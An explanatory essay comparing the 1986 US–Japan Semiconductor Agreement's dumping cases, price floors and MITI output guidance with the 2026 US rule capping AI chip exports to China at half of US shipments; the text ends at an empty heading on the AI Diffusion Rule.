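# The 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement and Today's Caps on AI Chip Exports

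## The 1980s chip dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

In the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986, a trade settlement, Japan agreed to stop its chipmakers from selling memory chips abroad at prices the United States considered unfairly low, and to help foreign firms sell more chips in Japan. Since January 2026, the United States has capped exports of certain artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China at half the total computing power of the same chip shipped to US customers. Whether the 1986 agreement holds lessons for this cap depends on how alike the two are. On paper they differ a good deal, because the agreement set minimum prices, which Japan met by cutting output, rather than an export quota.

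### Memory chips and AI chips

The 1980s dispute centered on two kinds of memory chip. A DRAM (dynamic random access memory) holds a computer's working data. Each cell pairs a transistor with a capacitor, which stores a tiny electric charge. The memory is called "dynamic" because the charge leaks and the chip must keep refreshing it. An EPROM (erasable programmable read-only memory) keeps its contents longer than a DRAM, and users can erase and reprogram it. In 1985, DRAMs made up only 7 percent of US chip purchases and EPROMs 3 percent, according to Irwin's *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996).

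DRAMs from different makers were nearly the same, so a price cut by one firm put pressure on all the others. Japanese DRAMs matched American ones pin for pin, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission, the federal agency that judges whether imports have harmed an American industry. DRAMs also came in generations, each with four times the capacity of the one before: 16K (about 16,000 bits) in 1976, 64K in 1979, 256K in 1982, and 1M in 1985. Once a new generation matched the old one's price per bit, sales of the old one could vanish within months.

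AI chips are logic chips, which perform computations, rather than memory chips, which store data. An AI chip contains thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add numbers in parallel, and these operations make up most of the work of training and running a neural network. US export rules rate such chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 16,000, and Nvidia's H200, the main product under the 2026 rule, scores just below that. TPP lets regulators compare different chips on one scale, but it doesn't include the speed of the memory that supplies data to the processor.

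### Learning by doing and forward pricing

Chipmakers spend heavily before they sell anything. Flamm (1993), in *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value*, puts research and development at almost 15 percent of the industry's sales and capital investment at another 15 to 20 percent. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more chip from an existing plant, is small by comparison. In a slump, a chipmaker therefore loses less by keeping its plant running at any price above marginal cost, even if that price will never recover what the plant cost. As a result, output keeps growing while prices collapse.

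Production also starts out badly. Early in a generation as many as nine chips in ten can be defective, and with experience the failure rate can drop below one in ten, as Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report. Economists call this learning by doing: unit cost falls as cumulative output grows. Using quarterly shipments of seven DRAM generations from 1974 to 1992, Irwin and Klenow estimated that cost fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. In symbols,

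c(Q) = c₁ × Q^(−0.32),

where Q is cumulative output and c₁ the cost of the first unit. A chip that costs $10 at the millionth unit would cost $8 at the two-millionth, $6.40 at the four-millionth and $5.12 at the eight-millionth. For chip factories in more recent years, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, find a rate of around 22 percent.

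American producers feared that Japanese firms moved down this curve faster, but the DRAM data did not support this. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one. Per chip, it learned as much from foreign firms' production as from that of other firms in its own country.

When making chips teaches a firm to make later ones at lower cost, the firm can profit by selling below its current cost, a practice called forward pricing. To use invented numbers, if a chip costs $10 to make today and the experience of making it will save the firm $3 on later chips, its true cost is $7, and the firm makes money at a price of $8. In the standard model, which Flamm takes from the economist Michael Spence, a firm sets output so that the revenue from one more chip equals the marginal cost it will reach at the end of the product's life. With ordinary assumptions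 about demand, the model implies a flat price throughout that life, but real chip prices fall steeply at first and then level off. Flamm gets closer to that pattern by fixing each firm's capacity at the start, which suits an industry where a plant takes a year or more to build. Firms then run at full capacity for some or all of the chip's life, and the price falls as yields improve.

In this version, a competitive firm may still sell below its current marginal cost early on, but not near the end of production, when there are no later chips on which to recover the loss. Selling below full average cost, which includes a share of research and plant, is even more common. If firms keep entering until lifetime revenue just covers lifetime cost, the price will be above average cost in some periods and below it in others, unless accountants allocate fixed costs so that average cost equals price in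 every period.

None of this rules out predation, which means selling at a loss to drive out rivals and then raising prices. Predation is hard to tell from competition on a learning curve because both can involve low prices, and *The Economics of Predation* (Besanko et al., 2014) gives the US–Japan chip dispute as an example.

### Dumping, export restraints and quota rent

Dumping in the older sense means selling abroad for less than at home. US trade law also treats sales below a calculated cost plus profit as dumping, and the chip cases relied largely on this cost test. Flamm notes that the first DRAM petition even acknowledged that US prices might have been slightly higher than Japanese ones.

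The United States can impose a lasting antidumping duty only if the Commerce Department finds that the imports sell at less than fair value and the International Trade Commission finds that they cause or threaten material injury to a US industry. Commerce takes fair value from prices in the exporter's home market if enough sales there cover the cost of production. If not, it constructs a value from the firm's costs plus a profit, which the law at the time set at a minimum of 8 percent. The dumping margin is the gap between fair value and the US price, as a percentage of the US price, so a chip with a fair value of $3 that sells for $2 in the United States has a margin of 50 percent. Because the test uses average cost, it will catch both predatory firms and competitive firms having a bad year.

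Besides charging a duty, a country can limit imports by pressing the exporting country to restrict its own sales, an arrangement called a voluntary export restraint. An import target is a promise that foreign sellers will reach a stated level of sales or share of a country's market.

Any limit on quantity that raises the price creates a quota rent, an extra profit that goes to whoever holds the right to sell. In a hypothetical market, exporters will supply any number of chips at $10, which covers their costs and a normal profit, and buyers want 100 million at that price. If the exporting government limits sales to 80 million, buyers competing for the smaller supply bid the price up to $14. The exporters earn an extra $4 on each of the 80 million chips, a rent of $320 million. Buyers pay all of it, and lose roughly another $40 million in value on the 20 million chips they no longer buy (half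 of 20 million times $4). A $4 tariff would produce the same price and sales, but the $320 million would go to the importing country's treasury. The example assumes no other suppliers; rivals outside the limit would sell more at $14 and reduce the rent.

### Who made chips and who bought them

High chip prices helped some American firms and hurt others. Merchant chipmakers such as Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), National Semiconductor and Micron made chips for sale to others and gained from high prices. Captive producers such as IBM and AT&T made chips mainly for their own machines. IBM was probably the largest chip producer in the world in the mid-1980s, but it bought more chips than it sold and wanted them cheap. Texas Instruments and Motorola made chips both for sale and for their own products, and Texas Instruments also had plants in Japan to protect. Computer makers without chip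 plants had the clearest interest in low prices. By Irwin's figures, chips rose from 6.4 percent of the value of US computer output in 1982 to 15 percent in 1986.

Five merchant firms, which made chips to sell, founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1977. In 1982 it admitted the captive producers, which made chips for their own use, to gain influence in Washington, but this let IBM and the others block measures likely to make chips more expensive. Individual firms and the government filed dumping complaints, but the SIA never did.

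The Japanese producers, among them NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu, were large electronics companies that made and used chips. Many had ties to a major bank, which helped them keep investing through a slump. From 1978 to 1985 they put about 28 percent of sales into capital spending, compared with 16 percent for US firms. Their share of the world DRAM market rose from under 30 percent in 1978 to about 75 percent in 1986, while the American share fell from 70 to 20 percent.

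American chipmakers thus wanted the government to step in. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, contrasts this with the US–China conflict that began in 2018, in which the industry opposed both Washington's tariffs and its export controls.

### From the 1985 slump to a settlement

US shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell by 8 percent in 1985, when chip inventories were high. The price of a 64K DRAM fell from about $3 in early 1984 to $0.75 by mid-1985, and the price of a 256K DRAM fell from $31 to $3. National Semiconductor, AMD and Intel stopped making DRAMs within months of one another. Motorola stopped as well, and United Technologies shut down its subsidiary Mostek. Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American merchant producers that remained.

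A federal working group attributed three-quarters of the 1985 fall in US chip firms' revenue to weaker demand and a quarter to lost market share. Japanese firms also had losses and layoffs. This looks more like a glut than a campaign to ruin competitors, although heavy Japanese investment in the years before had made the glut worse.

The SIA acted first, filing a petition over access to the Japanese market on June 14, 1985. It filed under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. US firms had 83 percent of chip sales at home and 55 percent in Europe, but only 11 percent in Japan, a share that had hardly changed in the decade since Japan lifted its formal import barriers. Skeptics in the Reagan administration replied that the SIA could name no current Japanese policy that kept chips out, and that the foreign share was nearly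 20 percent excluding chips that Japanese firms made for themselves. An early draft of the petition included a demand for import restraints if talks failed, but IBM and other large buyers had it removed.

Three dumping cases followed, with the margins that Irwin reports:

| Product | Started | By | Dumping margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K DRAMs | June 24, 1985 | Micron | 11.87 to 35.34 percent (final, April 1986) |
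| EPROMs | September 30, 1985 | Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor | 21.7 to 188 percent (preliminary, March 1986) |
| 256K and larger DRAMs | December 1985 | Commerce Department | 19.8 to 108.72 percent (preliminary, March 1986) |

It was very unusual for the government to start a case without a complaint from industry. Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce official who proposed it, later wrote that "shock treatment was needed in order to get some negotiating leverage". The Los Angeles Times reported in *The Growing Japanese Dominance of the U.S. Microchip Market* (1986) that Japanese firms already held about 60 percent of the US market for 256K chips. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors of 256 Kilobits and Above from Japan*, issued in January 1986, found a reasonable indication of injury, based on rising imports, falling prices and American producers'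 poor finances.

A margin of 108.72 percent means the US price would have had to more than double to reach fair value, but it does not mean the firm lost money on every chip. In the 64K case, only one Japanese company supplied profit data that Commerce could verify. Its profit rate was above the 8 percent minimum, and Commerce used that higher rate to calculate fair value for the others. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba and NEC all denied selling EPROMs below cost, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *4 Japan Firms Deny Dumping Chips in U.S* (1986). The Commission split 4–2 in its final 64K ruling. One dissenter, Anne Brunsdale, observed that the Japanese share of US DRAM consumption had dropped from 29.3 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985.

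Japan still had strong reasons to settle. Importers had to post bonds against the duties as soon as Commerce announced its preliminary margins, and after a final ruling the duties would apply automatically, with no room to negotiate. Japan also risked retaliation under Section 301, which the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 in May 1986 to recommend if the talks failed. Irwin (1996) points out in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* that duties would have gone to the US Treasury, whereas under an export restraint the Japanese producers could keep the rent, or gain from scarcity.

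Few on the American side wanted the duties either, with the possible exception of Micron. Captive producers and computer makers feared that chips would become more expensive in the United States than elsewhere. Merchant producers expected to lose sales in other markets to cheap Japanese chips, so in early 1986 Washington turned down a Japanese offer to limit shipments to the United States but not to other countries.

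The negotiators finished shortly before midnight on July 30, with final Commerce rulings due within days. The agreement combined price floors, monitoring of export prices and an expectation of higher foreign sales in Japan. *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (Reagan, 1986) suspended the market-access case only for as long as Japan fulfilled its commitments, so the threat of retaliation remained.

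## How the 1986 price floors and export monitoring worked

Japan's ambassador, Nobuo Matsunaga, and the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, put the agreement into force by exchanging letters in Washington on September 2, 1986. The United States then notified it to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade at the time. The published text, GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), sets an end date of July 31, 1991. It has one part on foreign sales in Japan and one on dumping. A secret side letter added a 20 percent figure to the part on foreign sales. Neither part limits how many chips Japan may export. The closest the text comes to a quantity is a statement that both governments intend to avoid policies that cause "inordinate increases" in production capacity.

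Separate contracts between the Commerce Department and individual Japanese firms created the price floors. In these suspension agreements, Commerce halted its dumping cases on EPROMs and on DRAMs of 256K and above, and the firms promised to keep their US prices at or above fair value. The wider agreement could not take effect without the suspension agreements. It left out the 64K DRAM case, in which the US agencies had already made their final rulings.

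Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to collect the firms' costs and prices for a list of other chips, including static memories, 8-bit and 16-bit microprocessors and some custom logic. Commerce set no quarterly floors for these chips, but Japan agreed to prevent US sales of them below fair value. Either government could ask to add products to the list.

### From a firm's costs to its floor

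A DRAM maker such as NEC reported all its US sales to Commerce, together with its actual and expected costs. Each quarter Commerce calculated the minimum price at which that firm could sell its chips in the United States, called the foreign market value (FMV), and told the firm what it was. Irwin describes this sequence, as does *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement* (1987), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programs for Congress. Commerce could also audit the firms' cost data.

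Bartl (1992), in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, describes a different route, in which MITI collected the data and passed them to Commerce. The agreement's text may explain the difference, since firms did report to MITI on US sales of the listed chips, and Japan was to encourage them to give Commerce the same data if the United States opened a dumping case.

The agreement's appendix sets out how firms had to count costs for the listed chips, and Bartl likewise describes Commerce's floors as average cost plus 8 percent profit. The calculation starts with manufacturing cost, which includes silicon wafers, labor, chemicals, electricity and equipment depreciation. Defective chips raise this figure because their cost is spread over the working ones, and idle time on a production line raises it too. Firms also had to average their costs over all the plants that made a product, so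 they could not report only the plant with the lowest costs.

General expenses come next: selling, administration, interest and research. A firm had to spread all the chip research of a period over that period's chip sales, even if the research served later products. General expenses had to equal at least 10 percent of manufacturing cost, whatever the firm really spent. Profit was 8 percent of the two together. If M is the manufacturing cost of a working chip and G the general expenses per chip,

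floor = 1.08 × (M + G), where G is at least 0.10 × M.

The lowest possible floor was therefore 1.188 × M, or 18.8 percent above manufacturing cost.

The appendix also lists 35 items that firms had to report about US sales, including freight, commissions, discounts and rebates. A firm that invoiced the full price and later refunded part of it would have had to report the refund. If a firm sold through its own US subsidiary, the price that counted was what the subsidiary charged its first outside customer.

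### Floors from old data

In a hypothetical example that leaves out assembly and testing, a finished wafer costs $600 and holds 250 chips. At a yield of 60 percent, 150 chips work, so each working chip costs $4 to make. Some months later the yield has risen to 80 percent, so 200 chips work and each costs $3. General expenses are 25 percent of manufacturing cost in both periods.

| Per working chip | Yield of 60 percent | Yield of 80 percent |
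|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| General expenses | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| Cost of production | $5.00 | $3.75 |
| Profit at 8 percent | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Floor | $5.40 | $4.05 |

If Commerce still uses the earlier costs, the firm has to charge at least $5.40 for a chip that now costs $3.75 to make. That minimum is a third higher than it would be using current costs, and selling at it earns the firm a profit of 44 percent of cost instead of 8 percent.

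Some delay was hard to avoid because the appendix gave firms up to 60 days after the end of a quarter to report their average costs. A firm could report its January to March costs at the end of May, and those costs would first affect a floor in July.

The delay mattered most for new chips, whose costs fall fastest. On Irwin and Klenow's learning curve, cost drops by 25% when cumulative output grows to about two and a half times its earlier level. A firm making 5 million chips a quarter would achieve that drop in about three quarters if it had already made 10 million chips, but would need more than seven years if it had made 100 million.

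The first price floors, which Commerce issued in August 1986, were far too high. Irwin attributes this to old production data and reports that the US price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled by late September. GAO blames the Japanese manufacturers, which at first refused to supply cost data. These explanations could both be right if Commerce used older figures because it had no new ones. Chip users protested, the SIA brought Commerce better data, and the next quarter's floors were lower.

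Even with up-to-date figures, the formula would have conflicted with forward pricing. Firms reported expected as well as actual costs, so Commerce could allow for some improvement in the near future. But the formula did not count what a firm would save on later chips by making the current ones. Bartl notes that Flamm criticized Commerce for this.

*The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Kaufman, 1994) recounts an extreme American case from the 1960s. Fairchild had a military chip that cost $100 to make and suited new television sets, but RCA offered a vacuum tube that did the same job for $1.05. Fairchild sold its chip to the television maker Zenith for $1.05, and within two years it could make a profit at 50 cents. The 1986 formula would have set a price floor of at least $118.80, so Fairchild would have lost the sale.

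Japan made a similar argument when the European Community challenged the agreement before a GATT panel. According to the panel's report, *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), Japan claimed that firms pricing this way could unintentionally sell below current cost.

### Why each firm had its own floor

Commerce set a separate price floor for each Japanese firm so that low-cost producers could still cut their prices, as Irwin explains. A single floor would have stopped Japanese firms from competing on price in the United States. If one firm's chip costs $5 to produce and another's costs $4, their floors are $5.40 and $4.32. Buyers will choose the cheaper firm as long as it has chips to sell. The other firm has to reduce its costs, wait for a shortage or give up the product.

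According to GAO, American negotiators expected companies in either country to leave the market if they could not make a profit under the price floors and monitoring. Excess capacity would then shrink, starting with the least efficient plants. The floors were therefore meant to reduce capacity as well as raise prices, and this part of the plan depended on allowing firms' costs to determine which of them cut back.

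### Prices outside the United States

The US government had turned down an earlier Japanese offer that covered only US sales, because that offer would have raised chip prices in the United States and sent cheap Japanese chips to other markets. Industry representatives told GAO that dumping duties alone would have created "an island of high prices" and given computer makers a reason to move production abroad.

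A US-only floor would also have been easy to get around. The suspension agreements bound the Japanese manufacturers that signed them, but not independent distributors. If a firm's US floor was $5.40 and its chips sold for $4.50 in Hong Kong, a distributor could buy them there and undercut the firm's American subsidiary. Bartl therefore considers control over sales to other countries necessary for the floors to work.

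Yet the agreement is much weaker on these sales than on sales to the United States:

| | Sales to the United States | Sales to other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Japan "will monitor" costs and prices | Japan "will monitor, as appropriate," costs and export prices |
| Price standard | Each company's own fair value | None, beyond a general aim to prevent dumping |
| Duty to act | Japan "will take appropriate actions" under its laws to prevent sales below fair value | None stated |
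| If the United States suspects dumping | Immediate consultations, limited to 14 days unless both sides extend them | Only the general clauses on consultation |
| US dumping cases | The United States keeps its full right to start them | Not mentioned |

Strictly speaking, the obligations in the middle column applied only to the listed chips, because the makers of DRAMs and EPROMs had made their own promises to the Commerce Department. The clause on other countries had no product list.

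The difference in wording reflects a dispute that the negotiators did not fully resolve. MITI and the Japanese industry wanted to make no specific promise on third countries, while the SIA considered such a promise essential. The United States believed afterward that Japan had to prevent dumping everywhere, but MITI later denied this. Irwin finds no explicit obligation in the text, but points out that Japan agreed to monitor "in order to prevent dumping", which implies some responsibility for the result.

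Japan's conduct partly supports the American reading. It monitored exports to 16 markets, which took 97 percent of its chip exports. In April 1987, under heavy US pressure, it gave Washington a position paper describing action to ensure that Japanese chips sold at or above cost in third countries. Before the GATT panel, however, Japan maintained that monitoring was "mere watching".

### How a price rule became a limit on output

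The negotiators did not specify how Japan would keep prices up. MITI told the panel that it did not set minimum export prices, although the European Community believed that it did. Irwin notes that MITI had no statutory power to make a firm cut output. Instead, it relied on its control of export licenses and on administrative guidance, the formally non-binding instructions that Japanese ministries give to companies.

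The US floors soon made the task harder. By Japan's account to the GATT panel, firms raised their US prices in the summer of 1986 and sold fewer chips there. The unsold chips stayed in Japan, where prices fell rapidly, and brokers bought them cheaply to resell in Southeast Asia. MITI could not expect prices to hold in every market as long as Japanese firms kept making the same number of chips.

MITI first asked firms in September 1986 to avoid dumping. In November it began checking prices through a licensing system that Japan used to keep strategic goods from communist countries. Only shipments worth more than ¥1 million needed a license, and some exporters split their contracts into smaller lots to stay below that amount. In January 1987 MITI lowered the threshold to ¥50,000. A 256K DRAM for Europe cost about ¥307 that month, so the threshold fell from about 3,250 chips to roughly 160.

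The number of license applications almost doubled, and some took several months. MITI said that it never refused a license because of price and that the delays were administrative. Irwin writes that delays could "unexpectedly arise" for firms that did not cooperate. The procedure would have allowed this, because until November 1987 MITI examined a firm's prices as well as the strategic risk before issuing a license. Firms also had to report their export prices, and false reports carried a penalty of up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥200,000.

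MITI influenced output more directly through quarterly forecasts of supply and demand. It surveyed chipmakers and large users, drafted a forecast, put it before a committee of producers, users and academics, and published the result. It then expected each company to bring production roughly into line with the forecast. MITI did not assign companies shares of the total, and Japanese antitrust law barred them from agreeing on volumes among themselves, but the published forecast gave them a common figure to follow.

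By the end of January 1987 the Reagan administration had given Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. In February MITI lowered its forecast and urged firms to cut production, by 10 percent according to Irwin. Japan's position paper, which the GATT panel quotes, gives larger cuts of 23 percent for the first quarter of 1987 and 32 percent for the second, both relative to late 1986. Irwin does not state what the 10 percent refers to, so the figures may measure different things.

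Not every firm went along, and the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments was reportedly among the least cooperative. Each company would gain most if its competitors cut output and it did not. Japan told the panel that monitoring helped to "stamp out suspicion" among firms that others were cheating, and that firms followed the guidance out of self-interest because they had learned that dumping brought trouble. The panel was not persuaded, because some firms had kept producing and selling as before between September 1986 and January 1987, when MITI's controls were looser. It concluded that the measures worked much like a formal system of export control.

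Irwin calls the outcome an "antidumping VER", meaning a voluntary export restraint that targets price instead of quantity. In a market that does not change, a price floor and a quantity limit have the same effect. In the earlier invented example, buyers want 100 million chips at $10 and 80 million at $14. A government can order exporters to charge at least $14, and they will sell 80 million, or it can limit them to 80 million, and the price will rise to $14.

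The two rules have different effects when demand changes. If buyers want 20 million more chips at every price, competing exporters sell 100 million at the $14 floor. Under a limit of 80 million, the price rises to $18, assuming each extra dollar still reduces sales by 5 million. If demand instead falls by 20 million, the floor keeps the price at $14 and sales drop to 60 million, while the limit lets the price fall back to $10. MITI had to meet a price target by adjusting quantities, so it needed a new estimate of demand every quarter, and a wrong estimate would leave chips either too cheap or too scarce.

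Cutting output could also raise the price floors. Suppose a plant has fixed costs of $20 million a quarter, plus $1 for each chip it makes. The average cost per chip is $3 if it makes 10 million chips that quarter and $3.22 if it makes 9 million. A formula that includes the cost of idle equipment would then set the floor about 7 percent higher, even though the plant is no less efficient. Japan used part of this reasoning in its defense, arguing that firms naturally charged more when lower output raised their unit costs.

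The SIA had asked for higher Japanese prices, but it criticized the production cuts. Its president, Andrew Procassini, said in September 1987 that the agreement required Japanese firms to price at or above cost, and that MITI was creating shortages to push prices up artificially. Micron had complained that a 10 percent cut was too small. The US government agreed with the SIA in principle. It told the GATT panel that the quantity of exports was irrelevant under the agreement, and that Japan's chip exports had grown significantly since it took effect. Growth in total exports does not show whether MITI's guidance limited exports of the chips it covered, because those exports might have grown faster without it.

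Clyde Prestowitz, the former Commerce official who had proposed the government's own DRAM case, thought the cuts followed from what Washington had asked for. In a passage Irwin quotes, he wrote that forcing prices up in the United States and elsewhere required Japan to make its companies earn a profit and to control excess production. He said this amounted to "a government-led cartel" and that MITI "had little choice". Irwin agrees, and finds it baffling that the SIA wanted Japan to charge more without selling less.

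Prestowitz has the better argument for early 1987, because demand was weak and buyers would not have taken the same number of chips at higher prices. But the agreement did not require MITI to impose uniform cuts on high-cost and low-cost producers. GAO found that MITI had done so, which protected the inefficient plants that American negotiators had expected to close. GAO could not tell whether MITI was unwilling to reduce capacity, lacked the power to do so, or expected demand to recover soon.

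The SIA's complaint is more convincing for the months after demand recovered. Cost-based floors would then have let Japanese firms sell more chips at the same price, but MITI's guidance held output down. According to Bartl, American demand for DRAMs rose by 30 percent in mid-1987 just as Japanese supply fell, and US prices climbed far above Commerce's floors.

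## How the 2026 cap on AI chips for China works

The rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, limits quantities directly and sets no prices. The 1986 agreement limited quantities only in practice. The United States applies the new rule to its own exporters, without relying on a foreign ministry, through licenses from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive goods.

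Companies already needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed their applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by moving some chips to case-by-case review. BIS and other agencies now weigh each application for these chips, and they can refuse one even if it meets every condition. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, argued in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

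### Which chips and buyers qualify

A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor and its memory exchange data. A chip with modest computing power therefore still fails if its memory is too fast. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for the same chips if they reach China from a third country. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so the chips have to pass through the United States first to qualify, and a 25 percent import tariff applies there. BIS also still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data center outside China. BIS could approve H200s for a Chinese cloud company's site in Shanghai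 but refuse them for its site in Singapore.

The rule's summary adds that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The amended regulation doesn't repeat that date, so it is unclear whether a later chip that met both technical limits would qualify.

### What exporters have to certify

To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the sales will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US users. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.)

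*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubts that any exporter could credibly promise this. TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and packaging lines as Nvidia's newer and better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which supplies about 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output through 2026.

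This objection is strong for newly made H200s but weaker for finished chips in a warehouse, which no longer need foundry capacity. The allowance for normal lead times also lets an exporter claim that a US order filled in nine months is not late if US customers usually wait that long. The certification covers only US customers, so an exporter could delay orders from Japan or Germany to supply China and still comply.

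Other certifications concern the buyer. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and describes the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Such a buyer also may not give model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, to users the license does not name, unless BIS agrees.

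Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory must have U.S. headquarters and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample it picks from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they name another. The tests show whether the chips match the application, but not where they go afterward.

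### The 50 percent formula

The quantity limit is one of these certifications. Let E be the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau. Let U(t) be the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States, from its first commercial shipment there until the date of the application, t. The exporter has to show that

E ≤ 0.5 × U(t).

Every H200 has the same TPP, so for this product the formula becomes a count of chips, allowing China one for every two in the United States. At the limit, China would have a third of the two countries' combined total.

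Counting TPP instead of chips would matter if a company sold China a weaker version of a product. Suppose it ships 100,000 chips to US customers and offers China a version with half the computing power. If BIS treated both as one product, the TPP formula would allow 100,000 of the weaker chips, while the wording in the rule's preamble, "shipments of the product", would allow only 50,000. But BIS would probably treat them as separate products, because the regulation identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, power use and the speed of its links to other chips. The weaker version would then have no US sales and therefore a ceiling of zero, which is a real obstacle to designing a chip for China alone.

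The regulation is less clear about whether the limit applies to each license or to all licenses together. Covington describes it as applying to chips exported "under the license". On that reading, with US shipments of 1.7 million, each license could allow 850,000 chips and three could allow 2.55 million. The preamble refers to "aggregate shipments" to China and Macau, which suggests a total of 850,000 across all licenses. The second reading makes more sense, because a separate limit for each license would restrict very little.

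Even if BIS keeps a running total, it is unclear whether it should count chips that it has approved but companies have not shipped. The formula refers to exports, so BIS could in principle approve far more chips than the ceiling allows before any are shipped. BIS had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China by November 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). In July, however, Kessler had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

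The regulation also does not specify whose US sales count. An applicant must report how many units have gone to US commercial customers, which could mean its own shipments or everyone's. Covington measures from when "the exporter" began shipping, which suggests the applicant's own. If every applicant could instead use the full US total, Nvidia and a company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips might each claim a ceiling based on the same sales.

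An application that fails the formula still faces a presumption of denial, which is not an outright ban. CNAS therefore calls the rule a statement of current policy and notes that the administration can approve exports above the threshold or change the rule at any time. US export-control law allowed BIS to issue the rule without seeking public comment first, and BIS could replace it the same way.

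### How high the ceiling is

CNAS begins with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of its Hopper generation by the end of 2025. That generation includes the older H100 as well as the H200. Because the H200 came into commercial use only in the second quarter of 2024, CNAS attributes two million of the sales to it. It assumes that 85 percent went to US customers:

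2,000,000 × 0.85 = 1,700,000 chips in the United States

1,700,000 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips for China

Adding the MI325X raises the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice what CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026. If BIS also approved the H100 and every other chip within the technical limits, the total would reach 2.3 million.

The 85 percent US share is the weakest part of the estimate. CNAS derives it from the location of all AI computing power in early 2025, when the United States had 74.4 percent of the world total and countries other than China had 11.5 percent. H200 buyers may have been distributed differently. If 75 percent of the H200s had gone to US customers, the ceiling would be 750,000. Nvidia has the actual figure and must give it to BIS when it applies.

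Starting from CNAS's numbers, the ceiling would respond to later US purchases as follows:

| What US customers do next | H200s shipped in the US | Ceiling for China |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying H200s | 1.7 million | 850,000 H200s |
| Buy 200,000 more H200s | 1.9 million | 950,000 H200s |
| Buy 200,000 newer chips that exceed the technical limits | 1.7 million | 850,000 H200s |
| Buy 200,000 newer chips within the technical limits | 1.7 million | 850,000 H200s, plus 100,000 of the newer chip if it qualifies |

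The ceiling can't fall, because U(t) counts every past shipment, including chips that owners have since scrapped. It rises only when an exporter files a new application that includes more recent US sales. Cumulative US sales of the H200 have almost stopped growing because American buyers began moving to better chips in early 2025. For the H200, the ratio therefore works much like a fixed quota of 850,000 chips for the product's whole life, which does not renew each year.

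Because the cap is based on old data, it allows the most exports of a chip after US customers have lost interest in it. The 1986 price floors also lagged behind events, but the cap's lag is deliberate.

The effect on the balance of computing power depends on which chips BIS allows to be exported under the policy. CNAS estimates that US computing power has historically grown about threefold a year. At that rate, if 850,000 H200s equaled 10 percent of the US total one year, they would equal about 3 percent the next year and 1 percent the year after. CNAS accepts that a fixed limit would let the US lead widen, but warns against extending the policy to Blackwell chips. If Americans were still buying a chip in large numbers, China's ceiling for it would rise by one chip for every two US sales.

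That link also gives sellers a reason to discount chips at home. Suppose Nvidia has reached its ceiling and would earn $8,000 on each additional H200 sold in China. Each extra US sale would allow half a sale in China, worth $4,000. Nvidia could therefore sell additional H200s in the United States for up to $4,000 below cost without losing money overall, if BIS approved the exports. As with forward pricing, Nvidia would recover the loss on some sales through profits on others.

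### The AI Diffusion Rule

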